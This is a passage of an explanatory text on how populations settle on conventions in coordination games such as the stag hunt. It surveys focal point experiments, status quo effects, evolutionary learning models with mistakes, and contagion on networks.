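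Conflicting cues can also leave people worse off than any single cue would. If half the players in the pure coordination game follow the payoffs and half follow a label on the worse option, they get 0.75 each on average, less than the 1 they would each get if they all chose the worse option.

### Experiments on labels

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested questions like Schelling's on two groups. They let the first group write any answer they liked and paid the second for matching a partner's answer. When asked to name a day of the year, about 6 percent of the first group chose 25 December, compared with 44 percent of the second. When asked to name a positive number, the first group most often wrote 7 (11 percent), while 40 percent of the second group wrote 1.

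Mehta and colleagues call an option primarily salient if it comes to a person's own mind, and secondarily salient if the person expects it to come to the other's mind. The switch from 7 to 1 suggests that people also look for a rule that would pick out a single answer if both used it. This is close to team reasoning.

People do not always use a focal point that would help them coordinate. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) offered students $5 for choosing the same item as a partner from a list of three. When the list was James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 percent chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When the two presidents were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, only 22 percent chose Tianjin, and the rest split almost evenly between the presidents. Two randomly chosen players would have matched about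 47 percent of the time with the obscure presidents and 34 percent with the famous ones, compared with 33 percent if everyone had chosen at random. Students could still tell that Tianjin was different, since 80 percent of another group picked it when asked to find the odd one out. The famous names apparently distracted them from choosing the odd one out as a way to match.

In all these games, every successful match pays the same. Schelling thought that labels would also help players coordinate when they disagree about which equilibrium is best. In one of his informal questions, matching on heads gave one player $3 and the other $2, while matching on tails reversed the amounts. Still, 16 of 22 people in one role and 15 of 22 in the other chose heads.

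Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found much less coordination in controlled experiments. When players had to match on X or Y for $5 each, 76 percent chose X, which gives a random pair a 64 percent chance of matching. In another version, matching on X paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, and matching on Y reversed those amounts. Of the players who would earn less on X, 78 percent chose it, but only 28 percent of their partners did. The chance of matching fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent that tossing coins would give.

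Most players in both roles chose the option that paid their partner more. Crawford and colleagues explain this with a model in which people reason only a few steps ahead. A player who expects a naive partner to go for the larger payoff will choose the option that favors the partner, and if both players reason this way, they fail to coordinate. Raising the stakes doesn't seem to help. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that coordination did not vary with the size of the stakes when the payoffs were unequal.

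In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) compared several kinds of conflict in one design. They showed 118 students a table with two discs and a base for each player. Each player claimed discs without seeing the other's claims. If the claims did not overlap, each player got the value of the discs they had claimed. Otherwise, both got nothing. The obvious cue was proximity, with each player taking the disc nearer to their own base. In a comparison version, both discs were equally far from the two bases.

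| Values of the discs | Chance of compatible claims, closeness cue | No closeness cue |
|---|---|---|
| £10 each | 80% | 48% |
| £10 and £11, nearer disc worth more to both players | 79% | 69% |
| £10 and £11, farther disc worth more to both players | 56% | 66% |
| £5 and £16, farther disc worth more to both players | 73% | 77% |
| £10 and £11, players want the same disc | 58% | 47% |
| £5 and £16, players want the same disc | 52% | 47% |

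When the values were equal, 86 percent of players followed the closeness cue and claimed only the nearer disc. But when both players would gain £1 by taking the farther discs, only 27 percent claimed the nearer one and 69 percent claimed the farther one. In that game, following the cue was a player's best choice if they were at least about 52 percent sure that the other player would follow it too, and most players evidently were less sure than that. Still, enough players followed the cue to make coordination less likely than it was without one.

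When the players wanted the same disc, the cue helped only a little. Isoni and colleagues expected it to work better if players did not know each other's payoffs, because they could not be sure they disagreed. Yet players who knew only their own values did no better than those who knew everything. When nobody knew which disc was worth more to whom, the chance of compatible claims rose to 62–64 percent, still well below 80 percent. People who suspect a conflict of interest seem to rely less on such cues even if they can't tell what the conflict is.

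Players can favor a label over a higher payoff if the setting makes that label seem like the right answer. In *The Power of Focal Points is Strong*, Bodoff (2020) had players try to match on one of two words, and the less obvious word often paid more. When players saw only the words, they mostly chose the one with the higher payoff. When they also saw a picture that the words described, they mostly chose the word that fitted it better, even though the other word was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Many real choices have this kind of context, so experiments with bare labels may understate how much labels matter outside the laboratory.

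### The status quo

The status quo is the equilibrium a population already plays, whether it is the better or the worse one. It is a particularly strong focal point because people naturally expect others to do today what they did yesterday.

In a population of 100 people who meet in random pairs, someone deciding whether to leave the status quo has to estimate how many of the other 99 will also leave.

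| Everyone now plays | Others who must switch before switching pays |
|---|---|
| The worse option in the pure coordination game | 34 |
| The better option in the pure coordination game | 67 |
| Hare | 75 |
| Stag | 25 |

Once people use the better option, leaving it makes sense only if about two-thirds of the others leave too. Joint stag hunting is much more fragile, because a rumour that 25 people are about to hunt hares is enough to justify joining them if people believe it. Maintaining a good status quo can therefore be as much of a problem as escaping a bad one.

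As with the two messaging services, expectations alone can keep all 100 people on the worse option, even if switching is free and everyone is rational and has no attachment to the old option. If each person expects 20 others to switch, nobody has a reason to switch, so fewer people switch than anyone expected.

Switching may also carry a penalty. If leaving the worse option loses a player the equivalent of half a point per meeting, the number of others who must switch rises from 34 to 50. For hare hunters, the same penalty raises it from 75 to 87, and a penalty of 1 point or more would leave them no better off for switching, even if everyone else switched.

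A related difficulty arises when people can rarely change their choice. Suppose that a tenth of the population can reconsider each month and must then keep its choice for ten months, as with contracts that end on different dates. Even if everyone plans to switch at the first opportunity, only about 10 percent will have switched in the first month, 20 percent in the second, and so on. Over their ten months, the first people to switch will find that, on average, about 55 percent of those they meet have switched too. That is more than the 33 percent the better option needs in the pure coordination game but less than the 75 percent that stag needs, so the first group should keep hunting hare and the change never starts.

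In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed another reason people may keep to the status quo, which is that they can't judge the odds. In his theory, a person may have a range of probabilities in mind instead of a single one, and leaves the status quo only if the alternative is better at every probability in the range. Suppose a hare hunter thinks that between 60 and 90 percent of the others will hunt stag. Stag is then worth between 2.4 and 3.6, and hare is worth 3. Since neither is better throughout the range, she keeps hunting hare. If she had started with stag, the same beliefs would have kept her there. This differs from plain caution, because someone who always prepared for the worst case would choose hare from either starting point.

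These explanations can look the same, because in each case people say they would prefer the other equilibrium but stay where they are. But they call for different remedies. A convincing announcement may change expectations quickly, but it doesn't release anyone from a contract. When people don't know how many others would join, a small trial can help.

### Is hare the default?

*The Schelling Choice is "Rabbit", not "Stag"*, a 2019 essay by the blogger Raemon, applies this to people who want to start a group project or change a group's norms. It uses an example by Duncan Sabien in which five hunters share whatever they catch. Hunting stag costs each hunter 5, and a stag is worth 50, so each gains 5 if all five hunt stag. Hunting rabbit costs each hunter 1 and brings in 3, so each gains 2 if all five hunt rabbit. If just one hunter goes after a rabbit while the others hunt stag, the stag escapes,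 the four stag hunters lose 4.4 each, and the rabbit hunter loses 0.4.

On these figures, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff if the chance that all four others will take part is at least 46 percent. If the others decide independently, each must be about 82 percent likely to take part. The hunters also start with different reserves. Elliott has only 5, so a failed stag hunt would leave him with 0.6, which is less than he needs to hunt a rabbit. He might reasonably refuse at odds that hunters with larger reserves would accept.

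Raemon concludes that in modern Western society, people should assume that others will choose rabbit unless someone has made the effort to get everyone to agree to choose stag. People who decline to join are not cheating anyone, since they may agree that a new norm would be better and still refuse to take on its burdens before enough others have accepted it. Raemon therefore suggests collecting commitments first and going ahead only if there are enough.

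Zvi Mowshowitz replied that whether rabbit is the default depends on the exact rules and on what he called the margin of coordination. Sabien's hunt has no margin, because it fails if a single person stays away. One failure would also ruin Elliott, but the hunters could easily prevent that if one of them gave him 1, or if they all hunted rabbits once to build up their reserves. Neither step would change the 46 percent.

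A stag hunt is easier to coordinate when it can succeed without everyone. With ten hunters, if the hunt needs all ten, each of the others must be about 97 percent likely to take part for joining to be worthwhile. If any eight are enough, that falls to about 80 percent. Mowshowitz's own example was his attempt to get his friends to leave Facebook. It didn't need everyone, so he could leave first, explain why in public and encourage those who followed.

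Mowshowitz seems to be right that there is no general default. Readers of Raemon's essay pointed out that some groups coordinate on stag by default, for example when people join in against someone who steals from an acquaintance. Raemon's rule fits new projects better, because the status quo there is for everyone to mind their own business. But a new project may not be a stag hunt. Raemon wanted more focused meetings at work, while a colleague valued the wandering conversations because they gave him room to think. They disagreed about which equilibrium was better, and Raemon later accepted that the example did not have the payoffs of a stag hunt.

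### Laws, announcements and common knowledge

Governments can sometimes change the focal equilibrium by declaring a new one. The legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that law can influence behaviour this way even without penalties. When two cars approach a junction, each driver wants to stop if the other will go and to go if the other will stop. If there is a right-of-way rule and each driver expects the other to follow it, following it is in their own interest. Similarly, after Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, it was in each driver's interest to keep right because they expected others to do so.

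The economist Kaushik Basu takes the argument further by treating the police officers and judges who are supposed to enforce a law as players too. A driver who fears a fine must expect an officer to impose it, and the officer must have a reason to do so, such as what her superiors will do if she doesn't. If the game includes all these people, a new law is only words on paper and doesn't change the payoffs. On Basu's view, a law can therefore work only by moving everyone's expectations to an equilibrium that was already possible.

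A declaration also has to be credible enough that the share of people expected to obey it passes the critical share. Suppose people think that about 60 of the other 99 will obey a law requiring them to switch. In the pure coordination game, that is more than enough for a move to the better option, which needs only 34. A move from hare to stag needs 75, so nobody would obey. Experiments on third-party recommendations are consistent with this. Cason and Sharma (2007) found that people followed recommendations more often when their partners were computers that always did so, which removed any doubt about what the other player would do.

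An announcement is more likely to work if it is public, because it can then create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose an organiser writes privately to 100 hare hunters and asks them to hunt stag from Monday. All of them get the letter, but each guesses that only 60 of the others did, so they all keep hunting hare. The organiser then privately tells each hunter that everyone got the letter. Each hunter knows this but has no reason to think the others do. If she thinks they still believe that only 60 of the others got the letter, she will expect them to hunt hare, and will hunt hare herself. If a third private message told her that everyone got the second, she still would not know whether the others had been told this.

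A public meeting removes all these doubts, because everyone hears the announcement and sees the others hear it. It still doesn't guarantee that anyone will hunt stag. The hunters have common knowledge of what the organiser said, but not of what they will all do on Monday. If they expect one another to ignore the announcement, each does best to ignore it too. As with the public forecast in a global game, more than one equilibrium survives, and which one the hunters reach after the announcement depends on what they expect one another to do.

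## Models of populations that learn and make mistakes

People can reach a convention without common knowledge or long chains of reasoning by watching what others do and adjusting. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) examine which convention such people would follow if they also made occasional mistakes. Both papers show that, in games with two players, two actions and two equilibria, the population spends almost all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the very long run, wherever it started. Later work showed that this result depends heavily on how people learn and what kinds of mistakes they make.

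### Ten students and two computers

Kandori and colleagues begin with ten students in a dormitory who each use one of two computers. When two students work together, they play the pure coordination game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, where the better computer is the better option. Each student meets all the others, sees which computer is doing better on average and switches to it. The students do not try to predict what anyone will do next.

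Suppose z students have the better computer. Each of them can share it with z − 1 of the nine others and earns 2(z − 1)/9 on average. A student with the worse computer earns (9 − z)/9. When three students have the better computer, those with the worse one earn more (0.67 against 0.44). When four have it, they earn more than the rest (0.67 against 0.56), and everyone switches to the better computer. The number of students who have to change by mistake before the rest follow is therefore four if all ten start with the worse computer, and seven if all ten start with the better one.

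A "mistake", or mutation, is any change that the learning rule does not explain. Sandholm (1998), in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives the examples of experiments, errors of judgment and newcomers who don't know the local convention. Suppose each student independently makes a mistake with probability 0.1 each period. The chance that at least four make one in the same period is about 1.3 percent, so students with the worse computer keep using it for about 78 periods on average. Seven or more mistakes in the same period happen less than once in 100,000 periods.

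For N players and the payoffs a, b, c and d used earlier, the number of players at which the first action starts to earn more is

z* = [N(d − b) + a − d] / (a − c + d − b).

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3 and ten hunters, z* is 7.75. Moving the population from all hunting hare to all hunting stag therefore takes eight mistakes, but moving it back takes only three. An individual hare hunter would switch once seven of the other nine hunted stag, but the formula gives eight because it compares what the two groups earn, and each of eight stag hunters has only seven other stag hunters to meet. As the population grows, z* divided by N approaches stag's critical share of three quarters.

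### Why the rarer exit wins

Both equilibria break down sooner or later, so neither is permanent. But the population can't leave one equilibrium twice without returning to it in between, so over a long stretch of time it leaves each equally often. If it leaves the worse computer with probability u per period and the better one with probability v, then

(share of time on the worse) × u = (share of time on the better) × v.

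At a mistake rate of 0.1, u is about 1,400 times v, so the students spend about 1,400 times as long on the better computer. The waits behind such ratios look like this:

| Average wait, in periods, for ten players | Mistake rate 0.1 | Mistake rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the worse computer (4 mistakes) | 78 | 500,000 |
| To leave the better computer (7 mistakes) | 110,000 | 860 billion |
| To leave joint stag (3 mistakes) | 14 | 8,800 |
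| To leave joint hare (8 mistakes) | 2.7 million | 230 trillion |

Rarer mistakes make every wait longer, especially the waits that were already long. If ε is the mistake rate, the chance of four mistakes is roughly proportional to ε⁴ and the chance of seven to ε⁷. The ratio of the first chance to the second therefore grows like 1/ε³, so halving the mistake rate makes it about eight times as large. As mistakes become very rare, the share of time the population spends on the better computer approaches 100 percent. In the stag hunt, the share of time spent on hare approaches 100 percent even faster.

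An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time a population spends in it does not shrink to zero as the mistake rate does. Dean Foster and Young introduced the idea in 1990. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction, so it takes more mistakes to leave. Payoff dominance does not affect how many mistakes are needed. The students end up with the better computer only because it is also risk-dominant, and by the same reasoning a population of successful stag hunters ends up hunting hare.

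### Small samples of past play

In each period of Young's model, randomly chosen people play the game, one in each role. Each looks at a random sample of recent plays, say 10 of the last 40, and chooses the best reply to that sample. A convention exists when people have played the same equilibrium in every period on record.

The samples have to be incomplete. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) illustrates this with two people who each choose whether to yield. They get something only if exactly one of them yields, and the one who doesn't yield gets more. If both consult the complete record and it shows only failures in which both did the same thing, they will draw the same conclusion and fail again, possibly forever. If each sees a different part of the record, sooner or later they will choose differently. Young proved that with sufficiently incomplete samples and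 no mistakes, play reaches some convention from any starting point, provided best replies can't trap the players in a cycle. Which convention they reach depends on the early history.

When people also make mistakes, only a risk-dominant equilibrium can be stochastically stable in a game with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria. In a stag hunt where each hunter samples ten past choices, for example, a hunter who finds at least three hare choices will hunt hare, and one who finds at least eight stag choices will hunt stag. Three mistakes can therefore end a stag convention, while ending a hare convention takes at least eight. The three mistakes need not happen at the same moment, as long as all of them are still on record when later players sample them. Those players then hunt hare deliberately, which adds more hare choices to the record. The number of mistakes required depends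 on the sample size, not the population size.

For games with more equilibria, Young's method adds up the mistakes needed along the easiest routes to each equilibrium from all the others, and the equilibrium with the smallest total is stochastically stable. In his 1996 example of marital property, if custom makes the man sole owner, the woman gets a payoff of only 1 and will propose joint ownership once a quarter of men do so. If custom is joint ownership, a man will propose that he be sole owner only once three-eighths of women propose the same. The totals are 5/12 for joint ownership and 13/24 for either form of sole ownership, so joint ownership is stochastically stable. Young concludes that conventions with very unequal payoffs are easier to upset, because a few mistakes are enough to tempt the dissatisfied side to try something else.

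He also proved that in pure coordination games of this kind, where players get zero if they fail to match, the stochastically stable equilibrium is always efficient, meaning no other equilibrium is better for everyone. So in these models, people eventually leave the worse of the two messaging services.

Seemingly minor details of how players sample past plays can change the prediction. Sjaak Hurkens studied a model much like Young's in which a player may draw the same past play more than once, so a single mistake can fill a whole sample. Bokrantz explains that one mistake may then be enough to move the population from stag to hare or back, so the population spends a positive share of the time at each equilibrium and the prediction no longer depends on risk dominance.

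### What if some mistakes are rarer than others?

Counting mistakes shows which equilibrium a population reaches only if mistakes are about equally likely at both. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, question that assumption. If mistakes are experiments, people who already get the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment, while people at a worse equilibrium may try something new, hoping to reach the better one.

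In their example, the better equilibrium pays 8 and the worse one 6. A player who is alone in choosing the better action gets 0, and one who is alone in choosing the worse action gets 4. Leaving the worse equilibrium takes mistakes by 60 percent of the population and leaving the better one takes 40 percent, so equal mistake rates favour the worse equilibrium. If the mistake rate is ε at the worse equilibrium and ε^α at the better one, the better equilibrium is favoured in a large population when α is above 3/2. Mistake rates of 0.01 and 0.001 put α at exactly 3/2. With 100 players, 60 mistakes at the first rate and 40 at the second then each have a probability of about 1 in 10¹²⁰, before counting the ways to choose who makes them, and the number of ways is the same in both cases.

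The stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3 requires a larger difference in mistake rates. Moving a population from hare to stag takes three times as many mistakes as moving it from stag to hare, so α has to be above 3. If hare hunters experiment 1 percent of the time, stag hunters would have to experiment less than one time in a million.

Bergin and Lipman proved a much more general result. If mistake rates may vary freely with the state of the population, any long-run prediction possible without mistakes is also possible with arbitrarily rare ones. This holds for almost any account of how mistakes affect behaviour. Vanishing mistakes therefore select an equilibrium only because the modeller has restricted how their rates vary. One such restriction keeps the rates in a fixed proportion. If people at the better equilibrium always make a tenth as many mistakes as people at the worse one, the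 original prediction returns once mistakes are rare enough. In the example above, rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001 favour the worse equilibrium again, although they have the same ratio as the rates that balanced the two equilibria. Real populations make mistakes at some particular rate, so the limit alone may be a poor guide to what they do.

Bergin and Lipman mention, as one reason for letting mistake rates differ, that people may make mistakes less often when they would lose more by them. In symmetric two-action games, this favours the risk-dominant equilibrium, because deviating from it brings a larger loss (in the stag hunt, 3 from joint hare against 1 from joint stag), so people are even less likely to leave it. The prediction is reversed only if dissatisfaction makes people experiment more despite the larger loss. Whether it does is an empirical question that can't be settled within the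 model.

### Learners who like or dislike risk

The standard models assume that people compare average payoffs. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let them care about risk as well. A player values an uncertain payoff R at

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where E stands for the average over possible opponents. When β is positive, high payoffs weigh more heavily and the player is risk-seeking. When it is negative, low payoffs weigh more heavily and the player is risk-averse. At zero, the value is the ordinary average.

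With these preferences, stag's critical share in the stag hunt becomes

(exp(3β) − 1) / (exp(4β) − 1).

The share of the population that must hunt stag before stag becomes the better choice is 75 percent when β is zero. It rises to about 90 percent when β is −0.5 and falls to 50 percent when β is about 0.61. Above that value, it takes fewer mistakes to move the population from hare to stag than from stag to hare, so a large enough population spends most of the long run hunting stag. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such switching point whenever one equilibrium is payoff-dominant and the other is "maximin", meaning that its action has the higher worst possible payoff, as hare does. Populations more risk-seeking than the switching point reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and more risk-averse ones reach the maximin equilibrium.

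A β of 0.61 is a strong taste for risk. Someone with that value would be indifferent between a sure 3 and a coin toss for 4 or nothing, even though the toss is worth only 2 on average. Most people would probably take the 3. Mohammadi and colleagues also study "logit" learning, in which mistakes become less likely the more they reduce the player's payoff. By their formula, the switching point in the stag hunt rises to about 0.90 under this rule, which requires an even stronger taste for risk.

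Risk aversion can also lead a population away from the risk-dominant equilibrium. If a lone stag hunter gets 2.5 instead of 0, stag is risk-dominant, but hare is still maximin because a hare hunter never gets less than 3. Under the rule in which all mistakes are equally likely, hare becomes stochastically stable when β is below about −0.96.

In the pure coordination game, by contrast, the critical share of the better option stays below one half for every β, so no amount of caution makes the worse computer stochastically stable. Mohammadi and colleagues prove more generally that an equilibrium that is at least as good on both criteria, and strictly better on one, is stochastically stable whatever the players' attitude to risk. They extend the results to games with more than two actions, but only when all mistakes are equally likely. Everyone in a population has the same β in their model, so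 it doesn't show how a few risk-lovers would affect cautious neighbours.

### Muddling and imitation

In the models so far, people choose the better action unless they make a rare mistake. *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) studies people whose learning is unreliable. From time to time, a person compares a recent payoff, which depends partly on luck, with the payoff they hope for. If it falls short, they abandon their action and copy someone chosen at random. Very occasionally, they copy wrongly and take the other action. People who are doing well are less likely to give up an action, but bad luck can make them abandon a good one.

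In this model, people switch one at a time as the population drifts from one equilibrium to the other. The number of people who must change still matters, but so does the strength of the pull back towards the first equilibrium at each step. In an image that Binmore and Samuelson borrow from Drew Fudenberg and Christopher Harris, the population in a mutation model jumps over the basin of attraction, while a muddling population has to "swim upstream" through it.

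They give an example with two actions, X and Y, in which the chance that a person abandons an action depends on the opponent:

| Chance of abandoning the action | Opponent plays X | Opponent plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses X | 0 | 0.75 |
| Player uses Y | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The two basins of attraction are the same size, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. Joint X is payoff-dominant, since nobody there is ever disappointed. When 90 percent of people play X, the next change is about 3.7 times as likely to be towards X as away from it, compared with only about 1.4 times for Y when 90 percent play Y. The population is therefore much less likely to drift away from joint X than from joint Y, and it spends nearly all its time at joint X. The difference is large enough that the population still mostly plays X if a small change in the payoffs makes Y risk-dominant.

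The same calculation applies to the stag hunt. Suppose that two stag hunters get 4 each, that a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and that hunters abandon an action with a probability proportional to how far its average payoff falls short of 4. The model then selects stag as long as hare yields less than about 2.53, whereas the cutoff under risk dominance is 2. Muddling therefore favours the better equilibrium somewhat, but not enough to select stag when hare yields 3. If hunters also abandon actions for reasons unrelated to hunting, the cutoff moves back towards 2. Binmore and Samuelson also let different learning rules compete, and found conditions under which the surviving rules select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

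Imitation can favour the better equilibrium much more strongly when people judge an action by only a few meetings. In the model of Kandori and colleagues, everyone meets so many others that luck in matching averages out. Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching*, instead keep the luck of random matching and let people switch to whichever action earned more on average. As mistakes become rare, their population selects the Pareto-efficient equilibrium even if the other is risk-dominant.

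For example, suppose 100 hare hunters each meet one other hunter per period, and two of them hunt stag by mistake and happen to meet each other. Stag has then earned 4 on average and hare 3, so everyone who compares the two will copy the stag hunters. Two mistakes and a lucky meeting are enough, however large the population is. In a population of stag hunters, those who switch to hare get 3, so hare does better only if they spoil enough hunts to bring stag's average below 3. Even if each of them meets a stag hunter, more than 20 of the 100 must switch for that to happen.

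The people in this example copy an action that worked without asking whether it worked because of whom they met. A hunter who thought about the other 98 would keep hunting hare. Less thought therefore leads to the better outcome here, but only if people compare results after very few meetings. If each hunter meets many others before comparing results, the two stag hunters will almost certainly meet hare hunters too, and their average payoff will drop well below 3.

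### Signals that acquire a meaning

Aumann's argument that a promise to hunt stag may carry no information applies to players who reason about each other's motives. In the evolutionary models that Sandholm reviews, signals start out with no meaning. Before each hunt, both hunters send message 1 or message 2, and a strategy specifies which message to send and what to hunt after hearing each message. Hunters sometimes switch between strategies that currently do equally well, but never to one that does worse.

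Suppose everyone hunts hare and ignores the messages. A hunter's message then has no effect on payoffs, so the mix of messages drifts until, by chance, everyone sends message 2. Now a hunter can send message 1 and plan to hunt stag only with others who send it. A lone hunter with this strategy does as well as everyone else, but when two of them meet, they recognise each other and get 4, so the strategy spreads. Once everyone hunts stag, the population never returns to hunting hare, because nobody can switch to a less rewarding strategy.

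A population can reach stag this way even if stag isn't risk-dominant, because the newcomers hunt hare with everyone who sends the old message and so take no risk. But they need a message that nobody is using, and in a large population drift takes a very long time to produce one.

### How long is the long run?

A long-run prediction is of little use if the population takes too long to reach the predicted equilibrium. In Sandholm's version of the model with two computers, 200 people start with the worse one and each makes a mistake 10 percent of the time. More than a third of them must make a mistake at once for the population to switch to the better computer. That takes about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ periods on average, or some 200 billion years even if a period lasts only a second. Kandori and colleagues acknowledge that in large populations the wait is so long that the equilibrium people play depends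 on history, and they give the QWERTY keyboard as an example.

A growing population is less likely to leave its existing convention, because each newcomer who adopts the convention makes it harder to upset. Sandholm reports that he and Ady Pauzner proved that if mistakes are rare enough, even a very slowly growing population will almost certainly keep its first convention forever. The effect can be strong even when mistakes are common. Suppose ten people start with the worse computer, one more joins in each period, and everyone makes mistakes 10 percent of the time. If they can leave only when more than a third of the group makes mistakes, the chance that they ever will is about 7 percent.

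Binmore and Samuelson distinguish four time spans. In the short run, a population stays close to where it started, and in the medium run it begins to respond to payoffs. In the long run, it reaches an equilibrium that depends on its starting point. In what they call the ultralong run, random shocks move it between equilibria so often that the starting point no longer matters. Stochastic stability describes the population's behavior in this last span.

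For a small group with frequent turnover, the ultralong run may come soon enough to matter. Ten stag hunters who err 10 percent of the time would stop hunting stag in about 14 periods on average. For a city or a profession, counting mistakes can show which convention would be harder to upset, but it gives no reason to expect people to have left the other one. A large population may keep hunting stag or using the worse computer indefinitely.

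The learning rule affects both which equilibrium is predicted and how long the population takes to reach it. Binmore and Samuelson compare the two models for a population of 100, where 33 people are enough to tip the population and the mistake rate is one in a thousand. With best replies and simultaneous mistakes, the expected wait is about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods. With muddling it is about 300,000, because a single mistake is enough to reintroduce the missing action, and ordinary unreliable learning can then spread it. Robson and Vega-Redondo also find relatively fast convergence. In the example with 100 hare hunters, if each makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, exactly two stag hunters will appear and meet each other about once in 540 periods.

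Sandholm doubts that either the basic mutation model or the signalling model can give believable predictions that ignore history, because in both the time a population takes to switch equilibria grows exponentially with its size. He makes an exception for models like Glenn Ellison's from 1993, in which people interact only with their neighbours, so a few mistakes in one place can be enough to start the switch.

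## Models of networks and why an inferior convention can persist

When a large population meets at random, dozens of people may have to change at once before anyone else has a reason to follow. Someone who deals with only two neighbours may change after just one of them does. Ellison (1993) compared these situations in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* and concluded that history mostly determines what a large population does if it meets at random, while people with small sets of neighbours may well reach the risk-dominant equilibrium in a reasonable time. But some networks contain groups that keep an inferior convention even when it is no safer than the alternative.

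### How hare spreads around a ring

In a ring of 100 hunters who all hunt stag, each plays the stag hunt, with its payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, against both neighbours and has to choose the same action for both. Two adjacent hunters then switch to hare by mistake. The hunter on either side of the pair now has one neighbour who hunts stag and one who hunts hare. Stag would give her a total of 4 and hare a total of 6, so she switches to hare. The original two stick with hare because each has the other as a neighbour. If everyone revises at the same time, hare spreads without any further mistakes to four hunters after one round, six after two, and all 100 after 49.

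Stag cannot spread this way. Its critical share is three quarters, so a hunter with two neighbours needs both of them to hunt stag. If ten adjacent people in a ring of hare hunters switch to stag, the person at each end has a neighbour who hunts hare, and so goes back to hare. The next two then do the same, and after five rounds no stag hunters are left.

If each hunter makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, two adjacent hunters in a ring of 100 will switch to hare together about once in 100 periods. With random matching, about 25 of the 100 have to switch together, which happens roughly once in 10²⁷ periods. A larger ring shortens the wait because the change can start in more places, whereas a larger randomly matched population lengthens it.

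On a ring, the risk-dominant action spreads, whether or not it is the better convention. In the pure coordination game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, a person with one neighbour on each option gets 2 from the better option and 1 from the worse, so two adjacent users of the better option can convert everyone else. A ring can therefore move people off an inferior messaging service, but it will also break up a successful stag hunt.

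### The contagion threshold

In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asked which networks let an action spread from a finite group to an infinite population in which each person has a limited number of neighbours. The action is a person's best reply when at least a critical share of their neighbours take it. A network's contagion threshold is the largest critical share at which some finite group can convert everyone through best replies alone. For people on a line with two neighbours each, the threshold is 1/2.

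On a square grid, each person has four neighbours. Someone facing the flat edge of a large block of adopters has only one neighbour in the block, so the action spreads only if one neighbour in four is enough. The contagion threshold is therefore 1/4. In a grid with m dimensions, each person has 2m neighbours and the threshold is 1/(2m).

Whether more neighbours make spreading harder depends on who they are. If people on the square grid also deal with their four diagonal neighbours, someone at the edge of the block has three adopters among eight neighbours, and the threshold rises to 3/8. Morris also considers a row of regions with m people each. Everyone deals with the rest of their region and with one person in each adjacent region. Each person therefore has m + 1 neighbours, but only one in the region the action is coming from, so the threshold is 1/(m + 1).

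| Network | Neighbours per person | Contagion threshold | Can the better option, with a critical share of 1/3, spread to everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Square grid | 4 | 1/4 | No |
| Square grid with diagonals | 8 | 3/8 | Yes |
| Cubic grid | 6 | 1/6 | No |
| Cubic grid with diagonals | 26 | 9/26 | Yes |
| Regions of three people | 4 | 1/4 | No |

Morris proved that no network has a contagion threshold above 1/2. His proof counts the links between people who have adopted the action and people who have not. If the critical share is above 1/2, each new adopter has more links to existing adopters than to non-adopters. When she adopts, her links to adopters leave the count and her fewer links to non-adopters enter it, so the count falls. The count starts finite and can't go below zero, so the spread has to stop.

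Suppose a hunter on a square grid hunts stag only if at least three of her four neighbours do. Each new stag hunter then removes at least three links between stag hunters and hare hunters and adds at most one, so the number of these links falls by at least two. A starting group with 40 such links can therefore recruit at most 20 more people. If people only make best replies to their neighbours, stag hunting cannot spread from a small group to the whole of a large population on any fixed network.

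Morris shows that the threshold is close to 1/2 whenever links are fairly regular and the number of people one can reach grows slowly with the number of steps. If an action spreads quickly at first, it reaches people who have little to do with each other and can't reinforce one another's choice. It is hard to tell whether growth is slow enough in real acquaintance networks. Morris cites Stanley Milgram's 1967 finding that the typical distance between two Americans was five steps. If each American had 500 acquaintances and none of these overlapped, three steps would reach 125 million people. If all 200 million Americans stood in a circle and knew the 250 people on either side, the typical distance would be 200,000 steps. Five is much closer to three than to 200,000, but that alone doesn't rule out contagion. In one of Morris's examples, most of a person's links are local and a few distant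 ones account for nearly all the growth, yet the threshold can still be close to 1/2.

### Groups that keep the worse option

An action stops spreading when it reaches a group whose members deal mostly with one another. Morris defines a group's cohesion as the smallest share of links that any member has inside the group. If the critical share of a new action is q, a group with cohesion above 1 − q will never adopt it by best replies, because each member has less than a share q of their links outside the group. The better option in the pure coordination game has a critical share of 1/3, so a group that starts with the worse option will keep it if each member has more than two thirds of their links inside the group.

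An earlier version of the paper, Morris's *Contagion* (1997), describes a population of families of four, in which everyone deals with the other three members and one outsider. Three quarters of each person's links are therefore inside the family. If a family still uses the worse messaging service when everyone outside has moved to the better one, each member gets 1 from each relative and nothing from the outsider, or 3 in total. A member who switched alone would get 2 from the outsider and nothing from the relatives. If all four switched, each would get 8, but even if they all know this, none of them has a reason to switch alone.

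As in the earlier messaging example, only expectations keep the family on the worse service. If one member switched, each of the other three would have two contacts on each service and would get 4 from switching and 2 from staying, so they would switch too.
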